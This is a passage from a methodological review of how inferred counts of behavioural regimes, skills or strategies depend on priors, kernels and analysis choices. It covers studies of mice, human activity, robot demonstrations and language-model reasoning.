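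In simulations reported in *Tree-Embedded Bayesian Factor Models for Multidimensional Categorical Distributions* (2026), keeping only a fifth of the data reduced the average number of clusters in a Dirichlet process mixture from 25.8 to 10.4 in one scenario and from 18.7 to 8.6 in another. In a scenario built around clusters, the average was 9.0 at both sizes, with no variation across 50 replicates. On one real data set, keeping a tenth of the observations reduced it from 106.1 to 10.9, and the paper suggests that those data have no clear clusters. Refitting to subsamples therefore appears to be an informative check. Extracting a final partition does not provide this check because, as *CliPS* points out, methods that do so return a partition whether or not the fitted model is suitable for clustering.

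### More features and other kinds of data

The simulated data in Chaumeny and colleagues' study had only two features, while a behavioural profile might have eight or more. In *Scalable Dirichlet Process Mixture Models with Unknown Concentration and Adaptive Covariance*, Pal, Mimoun and colleagues (2026) compared eight ways of modelling covariance, using variational inference. They first simulated 100 observations in two dimensions, from two clusters with the same covariance. Models that estimated one full covariance matrix for all clusters recovered the number of clusters poorly, even though the true clusters shared one. Models with a separate matrix for each cluster did better.

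Pal and colleagues then simulated data in 100 dimensions, with 4, 6, 8 or 10 clusters. The standard prior on covariance matrices, the inverse Wishart, adapted less well than priors that treat each entry of the inverse matrix separately. So even with the right kernel family, the prior on its parameters affects the count. *Hierarchical shot-noise Cox process mixtures for clustering across groups* (2025) found the same sensitivity to the prior on the kernel's variance in a related model.

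*Informed Asymmetric Dirichlet Priors for Multivariate Bernoulli Mixture Models* (2026) simulated yes/no data and fitted finite mixtures with deliberately too many components. With a symmetric Dirichlet prior on the weights, the mixtures consistently overestimated the number of clusters. The estimate depended mainly on how many components the analyst had allowed, and hardly at all on the parameter that is supposed to empty the surplus ones. *Bayesian Latent Class Regression with Interpretable Binary Profiles* (2025) proves that, for a fixed number of observations, as the number of yes/no features grows, there is almost surely some observation that the likelihood overwhelmingly favours separating from the rest. Adding dozens of behavioural flags to a profile may therefore raise the estimated number of regimes without revealing any new behaviour.

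Chaumeny and colleagues also used independent observations, whereas steps within an episode and repeated runs on one bug are dependent. If dependence creates extra clusters, they may resemble the pieces of the correlated component more than the singletons that change from one posterior sample to the next. Ten runs on the same bug, for example, would be grouped together in sample after sample, so a summary based on the co-clustering matrix would tend to keep their cluster.

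## Studies of animals, people and robots

Nobody knows how many regimes a real animal, person or robot has, so studies of real behaviour need another way to check the number they infer. A few have labels, such as a record of who was speaking. Others intervene on the behaviour, or compare the inferred regimes with a recording that the model never used, such as brain activity. Without any of these, researchers usually rely on how well the model predicts held-out data, which is weak evidence about the number of regimes.

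### Mouse syllables

Motion Sequencing (MoSeq) divides video of a moving mouse into short recurring movements called *syllables*, such as a turn, a pause or a rear (standing on the hind legs). Its model is a sticky HDP-HMM in which each state has its own rule for how the animal's pose changes from one frame to the next. The original version needed depth cameras, which record the distance to each point on the mouse.

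Weinreb, Pearl and colleagues (2024), in *Keypoint-MoSeq*, adapted the model to keypoints, the positions of body parts that a neural network tracks in ordinary video. When they ran the original model on eight keypoints, it switched between implausibly brief syllables. The tracked positions jitter even when a mouse is still, and the model treated the jitter as movement. Smoothing the data first didn't help, because it also blurred the real transitions. They therefore added tracking noise to the model, so that it can attribute a sudden jump in one keypoint to error. As with the correlated curves that Iwashige and colleagues studied, the solution was to improve the noise model and keep the same kind of prior on the states.

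In six hours of video from six mice, the new model found 25 syllables that human observers could easily tell apart. The count excludes states with a frequency below 0.5%. It also depends on the stickiness $\kappa$, which Weinreb and colleagues adjusted for each data set rather than estimated. They chose values that gave a median syllable duration of 400 milliseconds, a timescale supported by earlier studies of mouse behaviour and brain activity.

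At the shortest timescales, the model split fast walking in their fruit fly videos into six states, each covering one phase of the stride. As the researchers raised the target duration, the six states became two, for the alternating swings and stances of the legs, and finally one. All three descriptions of walking are reasonable at their own timescales, so the data can't determine which number of states is right.

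The example code in keypoint-MoSeq's *Exporting pose estimates* tries five values of $\kappa$, from 1,000 to 10 million, and users choose according to the durations they want. *Machine learning reveals prominent spontaneous behavioral changes and treatment efficacy*, a study of mouse models of Alzheimer's disease, set $\kappa$ to 10,000 to make its syllables about as long as those from another method, VAME. Similar durations in that study are therefore not evidence that the two methods agree.

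The number of syllables also depends on what the cameras record. MoSeq finds about 50 syllables in depth video, twice as many as in two-dimensional keypoints. When Weinreb and colleagues used six cameras to track keypoints in three dimensions, one turning syllable split into three, with different head positions, and one rearing syllable split into six. The transitions still happened at similar times, so the extra detail seems to have led the model to sort much the same segments into more types.

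The number of distinct syllables also increases gradually with more data because of the HDP prior, according to keypoint-MoSeq's *Code usage*. It gives this as a reason to collect more data when looking for rare behaviours, but some of the increase would occur even if the mice did nothing new. It also warns that large differences in body size can split one behaviour into several syllables, just as differences between bugs or users can split a coding agent's regimes.

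### What the outside checks confirm

Two kinds of recording that the model did not use strongly support its boundaries between syllables. Weinreb and colleagues recorded five mice with motion sensors on their heads for about 50 hours. The head's acceleration and orientation tended to change abruptly when a syllable began, but much less so, or not at all, when a state identified by any of three other methods began. In another 50 hours of recordings, dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum, a brain area important for selecting actions, usually rose at the start of a syllable.

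The evidence for the number of syllables is much weaker. The dopamine signals looked very similar whether the syllables came from keypoints or from depth video, although depth video gives about twice as many. We therefore can't use dopamine to decide whether 25 or 50 is closer to the true number.

Human labels have a similar limitation. In one data set of two interacting mice, people had labelled mounting, investigation and attack, and every fit of the model contained at least one state specific to each. This is good evidence that the model doesn't miss those behaviours, but the result would also hold if the model had split each one into five states.

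Weinreb and colleagues also simulated keypoints from a model with only one state, and keypoint-MoSeq found no distinct syllables in them. This test, which other analysts could easily copy, shows that the prior alone doesn't produce the syllables seen in real mice. It can't show whether some of those syllables are needless splits, because real movement differs from the model in ways the simulation leaves out.

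Interventions can provide more direct evidence. In earlier experiments with depth video, researchers reinforced individual syllables by stimulating dopamine release whenever a mouse performed the chosen one. If the mouse then performs that syllable more often, but not a similar one, that is a good reason to count the two separately.

*Unbiased quantification of persistent postural and motor deficits following spinal cord injury* matched nine keypoint-MoSeq syllables to three familiar behaviours: four to forward acceleration, three to turning and two to grooming. Three of the forward-acceleration syllables were significantly less frequent one day after the injury and still less frequent from 7 to 42 days after it. This confirms that the syllables measure something real about movement. But all three changed in the same direction at both times, so the result gives no reason to count them as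 three regimes instead of one.

The number of syllables comes from a single selected run, so it is not a posterior estimate like the histogram of $K_n$. Different random seeds give slightly different syllables, and Weinreb and colleagues consider full Bayesian convergence impractical, so they fit the model many times and select a run that resembles the consensus. The software also lets users merge syllables that look alike, so human judgement can affect the published number at the end as well as at the start of the analysis.

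### States that appear during learning

A policy that is still changing is harder to describe, because a new regime and a gradual change in an old one can look alike. In *Infinite hidden Markov models can dissect the complexities of learning*, Bruijns, Lau and colleagues (2025) used a model that allows both. They fitted it separately to data from each of 134 mice learning to turn a wheel according to whether a striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen. Each mouse completed, on average, about 14,800 trials over 24 sessions.

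The model is a hidden semi-Markov model with an HDP prior on its states. Each state is a logistic regression that predicts the mouse's choice from the contrast on each side, its recent choices and a constant bias. The regression weights can drift slightly from one session to the next. If behaviour changes too abruptly for drift to explain, the model can add a new state.

The model needed at most 12 states for any mouse, and the software's limit was 15. Most mice went through three stages, first ignoring the pattern, then responding properly to only one side, and finally using both. New states appeared less often as training went on, and most appeared right at the start of a session. The model may contribute to that last result, because it draws a fresh state at the start of every session, while a change mid-session requires an extra transition. But Bruijns and colleagues point out that earlier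 work on abrupt changes in behaviour found the same result.

The model could also find brief regimes. One mouse suddenly answered "right" to patterns on the left for about 50 trials. The model assigned this lapse its own state, which accounted for only a few dozen trials in each of two sessions.

A static model can overcount states. When the drift was removed, the average number of states per mouse that each explained more than 2% of the trials rose from 5.2 to 9.1, although the held-out fit was only somewhat worse. The extra states mostly divided gradual learning into stages. Bruijns and colleagues chose the drift variance by cross-validation over all the mice, and say it is critical to the trade-off between adapting an old state and opening a new one.

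The method of summarising the posterior also changed the number of states. Bruijns and colleagues built a co-clustering matrix of trials and applied complete-linkage clustering, so every pair of trials in a reported state had to be assigned to the same state in at least a minimum fraction of the samples. The results for one mouse were as follows.

| Minimum share of samples | Reported states | Trials assigned to a state |
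|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8 | 100% |
| 20% | 9 | 99.92% |
| 50% | 12 | 98.77% |
| 80% | 15 | 95.27% |

They used a threshold of 5% and say the results change little over a wide range of thresholds. That is fair for the large states, since even the strictest threshold leaves out less than 5% of the trials. But the number of states nearly doubles across that range, so anyone who quotes the number should also give the threshold.

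Before this step, they also excluded 12 mice because the sampling runs differed too much, discarded up to half of the 16 runs for each remaining mouse, and selected the main groups of similar samples by hand. The reported number therefore describes one prominent solution per mouse and leaves out much of the uncertainty.

The evidence that the states are real comes mainly from simulations and predictive checks. When Bruijns and colleagues simulated mice with one to nine states, the model recovered the states, including a single state that drifted from poor performance to good. The variance of that simulated drift was close to what the model assumed, which made the test easier. With real mice, a model with a single drifting state predicted held-out choices surprisingly well.

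They also tested whether two similar-looking states in one mouse had different error patterns, and found a significant difference ($p < 0.0006$). But the model had used the same choices to separate the states, so some difference was almost guaranteed. They recommend recording brain activity during learning, which would be a better test.

### Choosing the number by cross-validation

Many studies of animal decisions use an ordinary HMM instead and choose the number of states by comparing fits. Venditto, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic reinforcement learning reveals time-dependent shifts in strategy during reward learning*, studied 20 rats that chose between two ports. Each choice usually led to a particular one of two further ports. One of these gave water more often, and the better port changed without warning. Their model treats each choice as a weighted combination of simple strategies,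 such as repeating the last choice or planning a route to the better port, with weights that depend on the hidden state.

The held-out fit improved significantly up to four states. Compared with a single state, the median improvement was 0.77% with two states, 1.15% with three and 1.37% with four. Venditto and colleagues still used three states for the rest of the paper, because the fourth often captured quirks of individual rats and made general conclusions harder to draw. In the three-state models, rats typically explored at the start of a session, then exploited what they had learned, and finally became less engaged.

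These states predicted changes in response times and in the activity of the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain area involved in evaluating outcomes, although the model had used neither. A three-state model with no built-in strategies also produced very similar sequences of states. These results are good evidence that the rats changed strategy within sessions. But both checks used three states, so they can't show that three is a better number than four.

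*Cerebellar acceleration of learning in an evidence-accumulation task* made a similar choice. It fitted a related model to nearly 98,000 trials from 22 mice, found that the fit levelled off at three or more states, and used three. Such a plateau identifies the smallest number of states that predicts well, but does not rule out larger numbers.

Researchers who use a nonparametric prior still have to make decisions that affect the number of states. Venditto and colleagues chose three states and explained why, whereas MoSeq users make much of this choice when they set $\kappa$ and the frequency cutoff, where a reader could easily overlook it.

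### Conversation, driving and everyday activity

Studies of people sometimes have better labels, such as the record of speakers in the meetings that Fox and colleagues analysed. Ordinary driving has no comparable list of true manoeuvres or styles, so the number of states in *Automatic Identification of Driving Maneuver Patterns* cannot be checked against a true count.

Suherlan, Porcu and Maruotti (2026), in *Model-Based Clustering of Longitudinal Functional Data with Hidden Semi-Markov Models*, measured how much a model of everyday movement improves when it uses the order of the observations. They used smartphone recordings from 30 volunteers, divided into 2.56-second windows, each with three channels of acceleration and three of rotation. They fixed the number of states at three (locomotion, upright posture and lying down) instead of estimating it, and trained the models on 21 people and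 tested them on the other nine.

They compared a mixture that ignores order, an HMM, and semi-Markov models with different duration distributions. They also tried a simple alternative, replacing each of the mixture's labels with the most common label among the five windows around it. The table shows the gain in held-out log-likelihood over the mixture and the agreement with the true activities, measured by the adjusted Rand index. One kernel is a multivariate $t$ distribution, which has heavy tails, and the other is a "contaminated" normal, which allows a share of unusual windows with a larger variance.

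| Model | Gain, $t$ kernel | Agreement, $t$ kernel | Gain, contaminated kernel | Agreement, contaminated kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 0 | 0.842 | 0 | 0.891 |
| Mixture with smoothed labels | – | 0.889 | – | 0.902 |
| HMM | 1,316 | 0.858 | 754 | 0.906 |
| Semi-Markov, Poisson durations | 537 | 0.839 | 251 | 0.871 |
| Semi-Markov, negative binomial durations | 1,451 | 0.855 | 819 | 0.906 |
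| Semi-Markov, free-form durations | 1,473 | 0.846 | 859 | 0.909 |

Using the order clearly improves the predictions. Modelling durations explicitly improves them a little further if the duration distribution is flexible, but a model with Poisson durations predicts worse than the ordinary HMM.

Even when the number of states is fixed, though, better held-out prediction doesn't reliably mean that the states match the activities people recognise more closely. With the $t$ kernel, the free-form semi-Markov model predicted best, but the mixture's labels, once smoothed, matched the activities better than any sequential model's did. With the other kernel, the sequential models had at most a tiny advantage.

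How the model represented each window mattered more than order did. The models in the table give each state its own small set of directions in which its curves can vary. When Suherlan and colleagues instead reduced all the windows to one common set of features, the agreement of the $t$ mixture fell from 0.842 to 0.470.

The order of observations probably matters more when single observations are ambiguous. In one simulated data set with overlapping regimes, the mixture mislabelled 181 of 1,750 curves, the HMM mislabelled 46, and a semi-Markov model with the correct duration family mislabelled 33. Most of the smartphone windows were easier to classify than these curves. The volunteers also followed a set protocol, so the fitted durations don't show how long people naturally walk or lie down.

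### Several goals in one set of demonstrations

Robotics researchers began using Dirichlet processes more than a decade ago so that machines could learn from demonstrations without someone specifying the number of skills or goals. In inverse reinforcement learning, the analyst observes behaviour and infers the reward function it seems to maximise. Most early methods assumed a single reward function, which fails if the demonstrations come from people with different aims.

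Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, put a Dirichlet process mixture on the reward functions. Each episode has one reward function $r_k$ throughout, and the kernel is the probability of the actions under that reward:

$$P(a \mid s, r_k) = \frac{e^{\eta\, Q^*(s, a;\, r_k)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\eta\, Q^*(s, a';\, r_k)}}$$

Here $Q^*(s, a; r_k)$ is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and acts optimally afterwards. The parameter $\eta$ determines how reliably the agent chooses the better actions. A cluster is a group of episodes with the same goal, even if their actions look quite different.

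Three drivers in a simulated highway task had different preferences. Two drove fast and avoided collisions, one in the left lane and one in the right. The third drove more slowly and tried to hit other cars. With three episodes from each driver, the model found an average of 3.3 or 3.1 clusters over ten data sets, depending on the prior for the rewards. An earlier method, which needs a maximum number of clusters, found 2.2 when the maximum was three and 3.1 when it was six.

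The average alone is weak evidence that the model can infer the correct number of clusters, because the prior mean for nine episodes is already 2.8 clusters when $\alpha = 1$. The cluster assignments are stronger evidence. Their normalised mutual information with the true drivers was at least 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match.

Choi and Kim also collected three episodes from each of four players of a Mario Bros. game. One player was an expert at both collecting coins and killing enemies, one preferred coins, one preferred killing enemies, and one avoided both. The model grouped the twelve episodes into five clusters. It put one episode from the player who preferred coins in the expert's cluster, and one episode from the player who preferred killing enemies in a cluster of its own.

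Choi and Kim count only the first of these as an error, but the second is why the number is too high. The two enemy-killing clusters have similar inferred rewards, with the same value for killing an enemy and negative values for collecting a coin. The extra cluster is therefore a singleton that nearly duplicates a larger one, which is how Dirichlet process mixtures typically overcount.

A reward-based kernel assumes that behaviour is at least roughly optimal for some goal. The coding agent's loops probably don't serve any goal, so this kernel would describe them badly. Šošić, Zoubir and Koeppl (2016), in *A Bayesian Approach to Policy Recognition and State Representation Learning*, raise the same objection for fault detection, where behaviour can be arbitrarily far from optimal, so they infer the policy directly. Their method doesn't need a record of the actions, but it assumes that the analyst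 knows how each action would change the situation.

One model groups situations in which the agent follows the same local rule. A distance-dependent Chinese restaurant process makes nearby situations more likely to share a rule. The result is a count of local rules, which can differ from the number of episode clusters. A coding agent with one rule for when tests fail and another for when they pass would have two local rules, even if all its episodes looked alike.

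### Skills for robots

In reinforcement learning, a skill is a reusable piece of behaviour with a condition for when to stop. Early skill-discovery methods often treated every subgoal as a separate skill, so an agent could end up with many copies of the same skill. *Clustering via Dirichlet Process Mixture Models for Portable Skill Discovery* (2011) describes subgoals from the agent's point of view, so they can be compared across tasks, and then clusters them. Each cluster becomes a template for one skill's stopping condition.

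The stated aim was a "minimal, sufficient collection" of skills. A Dirichlet process mixture can reduce duplication, but it may still leave a few extra clusters. An unnecessary skill may not matter much for a robot, since it mostly wastes some computation.

Scott Niekum and colleagues soon moved from subgoals to whole demonstrations. In work published from 2012 onwards, they used a hidden Markov model with a beta process prior to divide recordings of people guiding a robot's arms into segments. The beta process lets each demonstration use its own subset of a shared library of behaviours, so one can include a movement that never occurs in the others. An HDP-HMM would instead give all the demonstrations the same transition probabilities. They later organised the segments into a flexible plan for assembling furniture.

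The size of the library still depends on the prior. In the standard version with one parameter $\alpha$, each demonstration uses $\alpha$ behaviours on average, and the expected number of different behaviours in $N$ demonstrations is

$$\alpha \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{i}$$

With $\alpha = 5$, the expected number is 14.6 for ten demonstrations and 25.9 for a hundred. It grows roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data, as it does in a Dirichlet process.

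In 2022, Villecroze and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks in *Bayesian Nonparametrics for Offline Skill Discovery*. Their method learns skills from recorded data, without further interaction with the environment. It uses a stick-breaking prior and a variational approximation in which the number of skills can change during training. They reported that it could outperform leading methods for learning skills offline in several environments.

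Task performance, the natural test for this kind of work, is weak evidence about the number of skills, because a robot with two nearly identical grasping skills may do a task just as well as a robot with one.

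## Experiments on language models

Language models are convenient for this kind of analysis because researchers can freeze one, give it the same prompt hundreds of times, and record its internal activations as well as its answers. They can also test whether a cluster is real by changing the prompt, which is much easier than intervening on a mouse.

### Strategies for solving mathematics problems

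Cui, Long and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Knows Another Way*, fitted a Dirichlet process mixture to solutions that language models wrote for mathematics problems. The models were three open-weight Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning stalls when every attempt at a problem fails, because nothing indicates which attempt was better. The researchers wanted to know whether the models could solve such problems in ways they rarely tried.

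The features came from hidden states, the vectors that the network computes at each token (a word or part of a word). Cui and colleagues ran each complete solution back through the original model, pooled the hidden states over an early and an intermediate stretch, and joined the results into one vector per solution. The mixture sorted these vectors into fine-grained components. They then read representative correct solutions from the stable components and merged components whose solutions followed the same general procedure. This left seven candidate strategies. The five that passed a further test were stepwise decomposition, setting up equations, applying a formula, reasoning backwards, and considering a counterfactual.

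The paper's text gives the seven and the five, but not the number of components the mixture found, the prior on $\alpha$, or the number of solutions in the data. We therefore can't compare the inferred number of components with its prior expectation, or tell whether the researchers merged ten components or a hundred.

This matters less for their purpose than it would for counting strategies. They treat each strategy as a group of small components. Merging can repair a mixture that has split one strategy into several components, but it can't separate two strategies that share a component, so it is safer to have too many components than too few. Merging may also remove splits that reflect the problem instead of the strategy. Hidden states depend on both, so a mixture could easily give geometry and algebra separate components even when the strategy is the same.

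However, the number seven depends on what the readers considered the same procedure. The instructions that Cui and colleagues wrote for three of the five final strategies all tell the model to work step by step, and another reader might have merged some of them. Reading only correct solutions also excludes regimes of failure. Any solutions that repeated the same steps without reaching an answer could have formed a clear component and still not become a strategy.

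### Testing a cluster by prompting

To test the seven candidates, Cui and colleagues generated solutions to a separate set of problems under four conditions:

- the problem alone
- the problem with example solutions from the candidate strategy
- the problem with a short description of the strategy
- the problem with a placebo, an instruction of similar length and form that named no particular procedure

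A candidate passed only if the examples and the description each consistently led to more solutions in the candidate's region than the plain problem and the placebo did. The descriptions shifted solutions 88% as much as the examples did, while the placebo had a negligible effect.

The placebo rules out that adding any instruction at all would have moved the solutions. The features come from the solution and the original problem, without the added instruction, so the shift must reflect a change in what the model wrote. This is good evidence that the five clusters correspond to things the model can do, which a good statistical fit alone could not have shown.

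The test can only lower the number of strategies, and the two rejected candidates may be real habits that the model can't adopt on request. The count of five therefore includes only strategies that the mixture separated, the readers recognised and the model could follow when asked. A safety team may care more about habits that fail this test, because they appear without anyone asking for them.

The rule for passing also doesn't compare the strategies with one another. Cui and colleagues report that the instructions lead to distinct regions, which supports counting them separately. A stricter rule would require each description to increase its own region more than any of the other four descriptions does.

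For later measurements, they narrowed each strategy to the components that respond most to its instruction. The response of component $k$ to strategy $z$ is the ratio

$$\ell_z(k) = \frac{P(k \mid z)}{P(k \mid \varnothing)}$$

where $\varnothing$ means no instruction. They ranked the strategy's components by this ratio and kept the highest until these held half of the guided solutions that fell in any of the strategy's components. The result is the strategy's *footprint*. Many solutions can fall outside all five footprints, so the five strategies aren't a complete list of what the model does.

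The same strategies appeared in all three sizes of model, though the smallest responded slightly less strongly to prompting. This is somewhat reassuring, but the models belong to one family and presumably share much of their training data.

Cui and colleagues then used the strategies in training, dividing a fixed number of attempts between the plain problem and the five instructions. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 36.9 on mathematics benchmarks with all five strategies, 36.3 with four, 36.1 with three, 34.6 with two and 35.3 with one. The reported spreads for the reduced sets are between 0.3 and 0.6, so these scores barely distinguish three strategies from five. Task performance is therefore weak evidence about the number of strategies, as it was for robot skills.

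The researchers got better evidence about the content of the five discovered strategies by replacing them with generic instructions, such as looking for an analogy. Of the held-out problems that the original model had failed in all 16 attempts, the trained model solved 26% with the discovered strategies, 19% with the generic instructions, and 17% after ordinary training.

### Following fixed clusters through training

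Cui and colleagues froze the feature extractor, the mixture and the footprints before training began, then assigned solutions from each checkpoint to the original components. Refitting the mixture at every checkpoint would have made it hard to match old clusters to new ones, and the number of clusters could have changed just because the sample of solutions was different.

At checkpoint $t$, they measured the effect of strategy $z$'s instruction by the Jensen–Shannon divergence $D_t(z)$, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. Here it compares the distributions over components with and without the instruction. If $D_t$ falls, the instruction has less effect, either because the model now uses the strategy unprompted or because it has stopped responding to the instruction. To tell these apart, they compared two quantities:

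$$\delta_t = 1 - \frac{D_t}{D_0}, \qquad \iota_t = \frac{P_t(C \mid \varnothing) - P_0(C \mid \varnothing)}{P_0(C \mid z) - P_0(C \mid \varnothing)}$$

where $C$ is the strategy's original footprint. The difference $L_t = \delta_t - \iota_t$ is meant to measure lost access to the strategy. Suppose the footprint initially holds 10% of solutions without the instruction and 50% with it. If training raises the first figure to 50%, then $\delta_t$ and $\iota_t$ are both about 1 and $L_t$ is near 0, so the model has absorbed the strategy. If the instruction stops working and both figures are 10%, then $\delta_t$ is about 1, $\iota_t$ is 0 and $L_t$ is about 1. In ordinary reinforcement learning, Cui and colleagues found that the model absorbed some strategies and lost access to others.

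Intermediate values are harder to interpret, because the divergence shrinks faster than the difference in proportions. If unprompted use rises from 10% to 30% and guided use stays at 50%, the model is halfway to absorbing the strategy and has lost nothing. But treating the footprint and everything outside it as two categories gives $\delta_t = 0.79$ and $\iota_t = 0.5$, so $L_t$ is 0.29. A moderate positive value midway through training may therefore be an artefact.

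Frozen clusters make checkpoints comparable, but they can't reveal a new regime because every solution must be assigned to an existing component. Detecting new behaviour also requires checking whether recent solutions match all the existing components poorly, or fitting a new mixture to those solutions.

### States within a chain of reasoning

A model may also change what it is doing partway through a solution. To study this, Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, compared base language models with versions further trained to reason at length. They recorded one hidden state at the end of each sentence and used a neural network to compress it into a short vector $z_t$. They then fitted a switching dynamical system, a relative of the hidden Markov model in which each state has its own linear rule for the next vector:

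$$z_{t+1} = A_{s_t} z_t + b_{s_t} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $s_t$ is the hidden state and $\varepsilon_t$ is noise. The model does not use a Dirichlet process, and the number of states was selected using BIC.

Harrasse and colleagues summarise the result with an *effective number of states*, defined as $\exp(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k)$, where $p_k$ is the share of steps in state $k$. Five equally common states have an effective number of 5, and unequal shares lower it. For the coding agent's regimes, with shares of 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02, it is 2.12. Removing the loops, which have the 0.02 share, would lower it only to 1.95, so a rare regime barely affects this measure.

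| Model pair | Base | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 2.60 | 5.30 |
| Qwen-14B | 3.00 | 5.80 |
| Llama-8B | 4.60 | 4.65 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 5.25 | 5.59 |

Averaged over four sets of problems, the number roughly doubles for two pairs and hardly changes for the other two. The average for Llama-8B hardly changes because its number rises from 3.00 to 5.20 on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but falls on the other three sets.

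The values also look more like averages of whole numbers than like the formula's output. On two sets of problems, the base Qwen-1.5B scores exactly 2.00 with no variation between runs, which the formula would give only if two states were equally common every time. If the table instead shows how many states each fit used, a rare state counts as much as a common one.

A control experiment makes the increase harder to interpret. Harrasse and colleagues fixed the number of states at five and kept only the problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, that both the base and reasoning versions of a model had solved. The two versions then used all five states equally fully but differed in how long they stayed in each one. Qwen-14B stayed in a state for an average of 2.86 sentences before reasoning training and 8.65 after it. The evidence that reasoning training makes states last longer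 is therefore stronger than the evidence that it adds states.

Length may also contribute to the difference. Reasoning models usually write longer solutions, and with more data BIC favours extra states for smaller departures from linearity. The paper's controls cover correctness, sentence order, the compression network and the prior on transitions, but none equalises the amount of text.

The number of states the fitted model uses also depends on the analysis method. It often rose when Harrasse and colleagues compressed the hidden states by principal component analysis, and tended to fall when they kept their network but estimated the dynamics in another way.

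Shuffling the sentences gives clearer evidence that order matters. Harrasse and colleagues measured how much better the switching model predicts the next vector than a single linear rule does. For three of the model pairs on GSM8K and MATH-500, the gain in explained variance was between 0.035 and 0.116 with the sentences in their real order. After shuffling, it ranged from −0.047 to −0.437.

This shows that the switching model depends on the real order of the sentences. It doesn't show how many states there are, since shuffling would harm a model with three useful states as well as one with six. In all six comparisons with the real order, the base model also gained more from switching than its reasoning version did, so a larger number of states didn't go with a larger benefit.

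Duplicating a state, like duplicating a mixture component, need not change the fit, but Harrasse and colleagues prove that it can make the model seem to switch more often. Suppose a state covers 40% of steps and continues with probability 0.9. If the model picks between two equally common copies at random whenever the state continues, persistence (the overall chance of staying in the same state) falls by $0.4 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.18$. A sudden drop in persistence when the analyst adds one state therefore suggests that the new state may be a copy. Selection by BIC would exclude an exact copy, but with real data two near-copies may each fit slightly better than the original.

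Harrasse and colleagues also intervened on a base model as it wrote, repeatedly nudging its activations towards the reasoning model's most likely next state. On 50 GSM8K problems that Qwen-1.5B had failed in eight attempts, the nudged model solved 60% within eight new attempts. The paper compares this with a base rate of zero, but that rate is zero only because the researchers chose problems the model had failed. The model would probably have solved some of them in eight more attempts without nudging. A nudge of the same size in a random direction would have been a useful control. Even a convincing effect would show only that the dynamics matter, and would not confirm the number of states.

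An earlier study also found a small number of states, and the exact number was similarly uncertain. In *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, Carson and Reisizadeh (2025) collected about 40,000 transitions between sentences from eight language models. They predicted each hidden state from the previous one with a single linear rule, then fitted normal mixtures to the errors. BIC and AIC suggested four components.

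A switching model with four regimes explained about 68% of the variance in new data, compared with 51% for the single rule. The switching model also worked in a reduced space of 40 dimensions, which may account for part of the improvement. When only the number of regimes changed, four regimes explained 74% and one explained 58%. These results are good evidence for more than one regime but weaker evidence for exactly four, which Carson and Reisizadeh present as a simplification of a more complex structure.

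The regimes also differed between language models. A switching model fitted to Llama-2-70B on GSM8K explained 73% of the variance for Llama-2-70B but only 48% for Mistral-7B on the same problems. The number of regimes for eight models together may therefore not be right for any one of them.

In a second experiment, on misinformation planted in prompts, Carson and Reisizadeh chose three regimes based on their reading of the data, in which the language model usually rejected or accepted the false claim, with a transition between the two. Three was a useful number, since the fitted model predicted Llama-2-70B's final position with 88% accuracy.

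### Disagreement between clustering methods

Each of these studies uses one main method, so they can't show how much the estimated number of clusters depends on the method. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) applied several methods to the same responses. They were checking a claim by Jiang and colleagues (2025) that different language models give such similar answers that their metaphors for time "form just two primary clusters", one about rivers and one about weavers.

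Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors about 12 topics, 50 times per model and topic. They converted each response into an embedding, a vector meant to represent its meaning, and clustered the 750 embeddings for each topic in three ways. First, they fitted a finite mixture of von Mises–Fisher distributions, which describe directions, and used BIC to choose the number of components. They also used HDBSCAN to find dense regions, and a spectral method to find groups that are only weakly connected to each other in a network of similar responses.

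For the topic of time, a language model, Claude Fable 5, also labelled what each response compared time to, using only the text. Separately, it assigned one main idea to each response in a sample of 100 per topic.

| Method | Time | Range over 12 topics |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture model with BIC | 31 | 22–41 |
| Density clustering | 11 | 6–17 |
| Spectral method | 14 | 4–23 |
| Comparison labels, effective number | 6.23 | – |
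| Same labels, only responses with one metaphor | 1.86 | – |
| One main idea per response, effective number | 1.63 | 1.57–4.90 |

The last three rows give effective numbers, which would be lower than a plain count even if every method found the same groups. The labels include 37 different comparisons. Still, the three clustering methods differ by a factor of nearly three on the same vectors, and the effective number of labels changes by a factor of more than three depending on how the labels are treated.

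Much of the disagreement arises because the methods count different things. A mixture component is a group that fits the kernel, so a group whose shape doesn't match the kernel may need several components. A content label ignores wording, so hundreds of responses can share the label "river" while making different points about time, and the labels recorded 49 such points under "river" alone.

In data from Jiang and colleagues, the cosine similarity of two embeddings was only a modest guide to whether two responses to a prompt shared an idea. The median similarity was about 0.70 to 0.72 for responses that gave different ideas for the same prompt, and 0.11 for responses to different prompts. An analyst who pools responses to many prompts would therefore probably find clusters that correspond to the prompts before finding any regimes.

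Of the 750 responses, 132 offered several metaphors. A mixture has to assign each of these responses to one component, although it belongs to several groups. Labelling avoids this problem because a response can have more than one label, but every metaphor in the response then contributes to the effective number. Excluding these 132 responses lowers the effective number from 6.23 to 1.86.

Settings within one method can matter as much as the choice of method. When Schaeffer and colleagues raised HDBSCAN's minimum cluster size from 5 responses to 50, the median number of clusters over the 12 topics fell from 32.5 to 4. They also applied the mixture model to 2,150 responses that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 models, which gave 42 clusters. Samples of 750 responses from 15 of those models gave 16 to 18. In theory, the wrong kernel makes the count rise with sample size, although here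 the larger sample also included more models.

None of these methods is a Dirichlet process mixture, but the result is a warning for anyone who uses one on embeddings.

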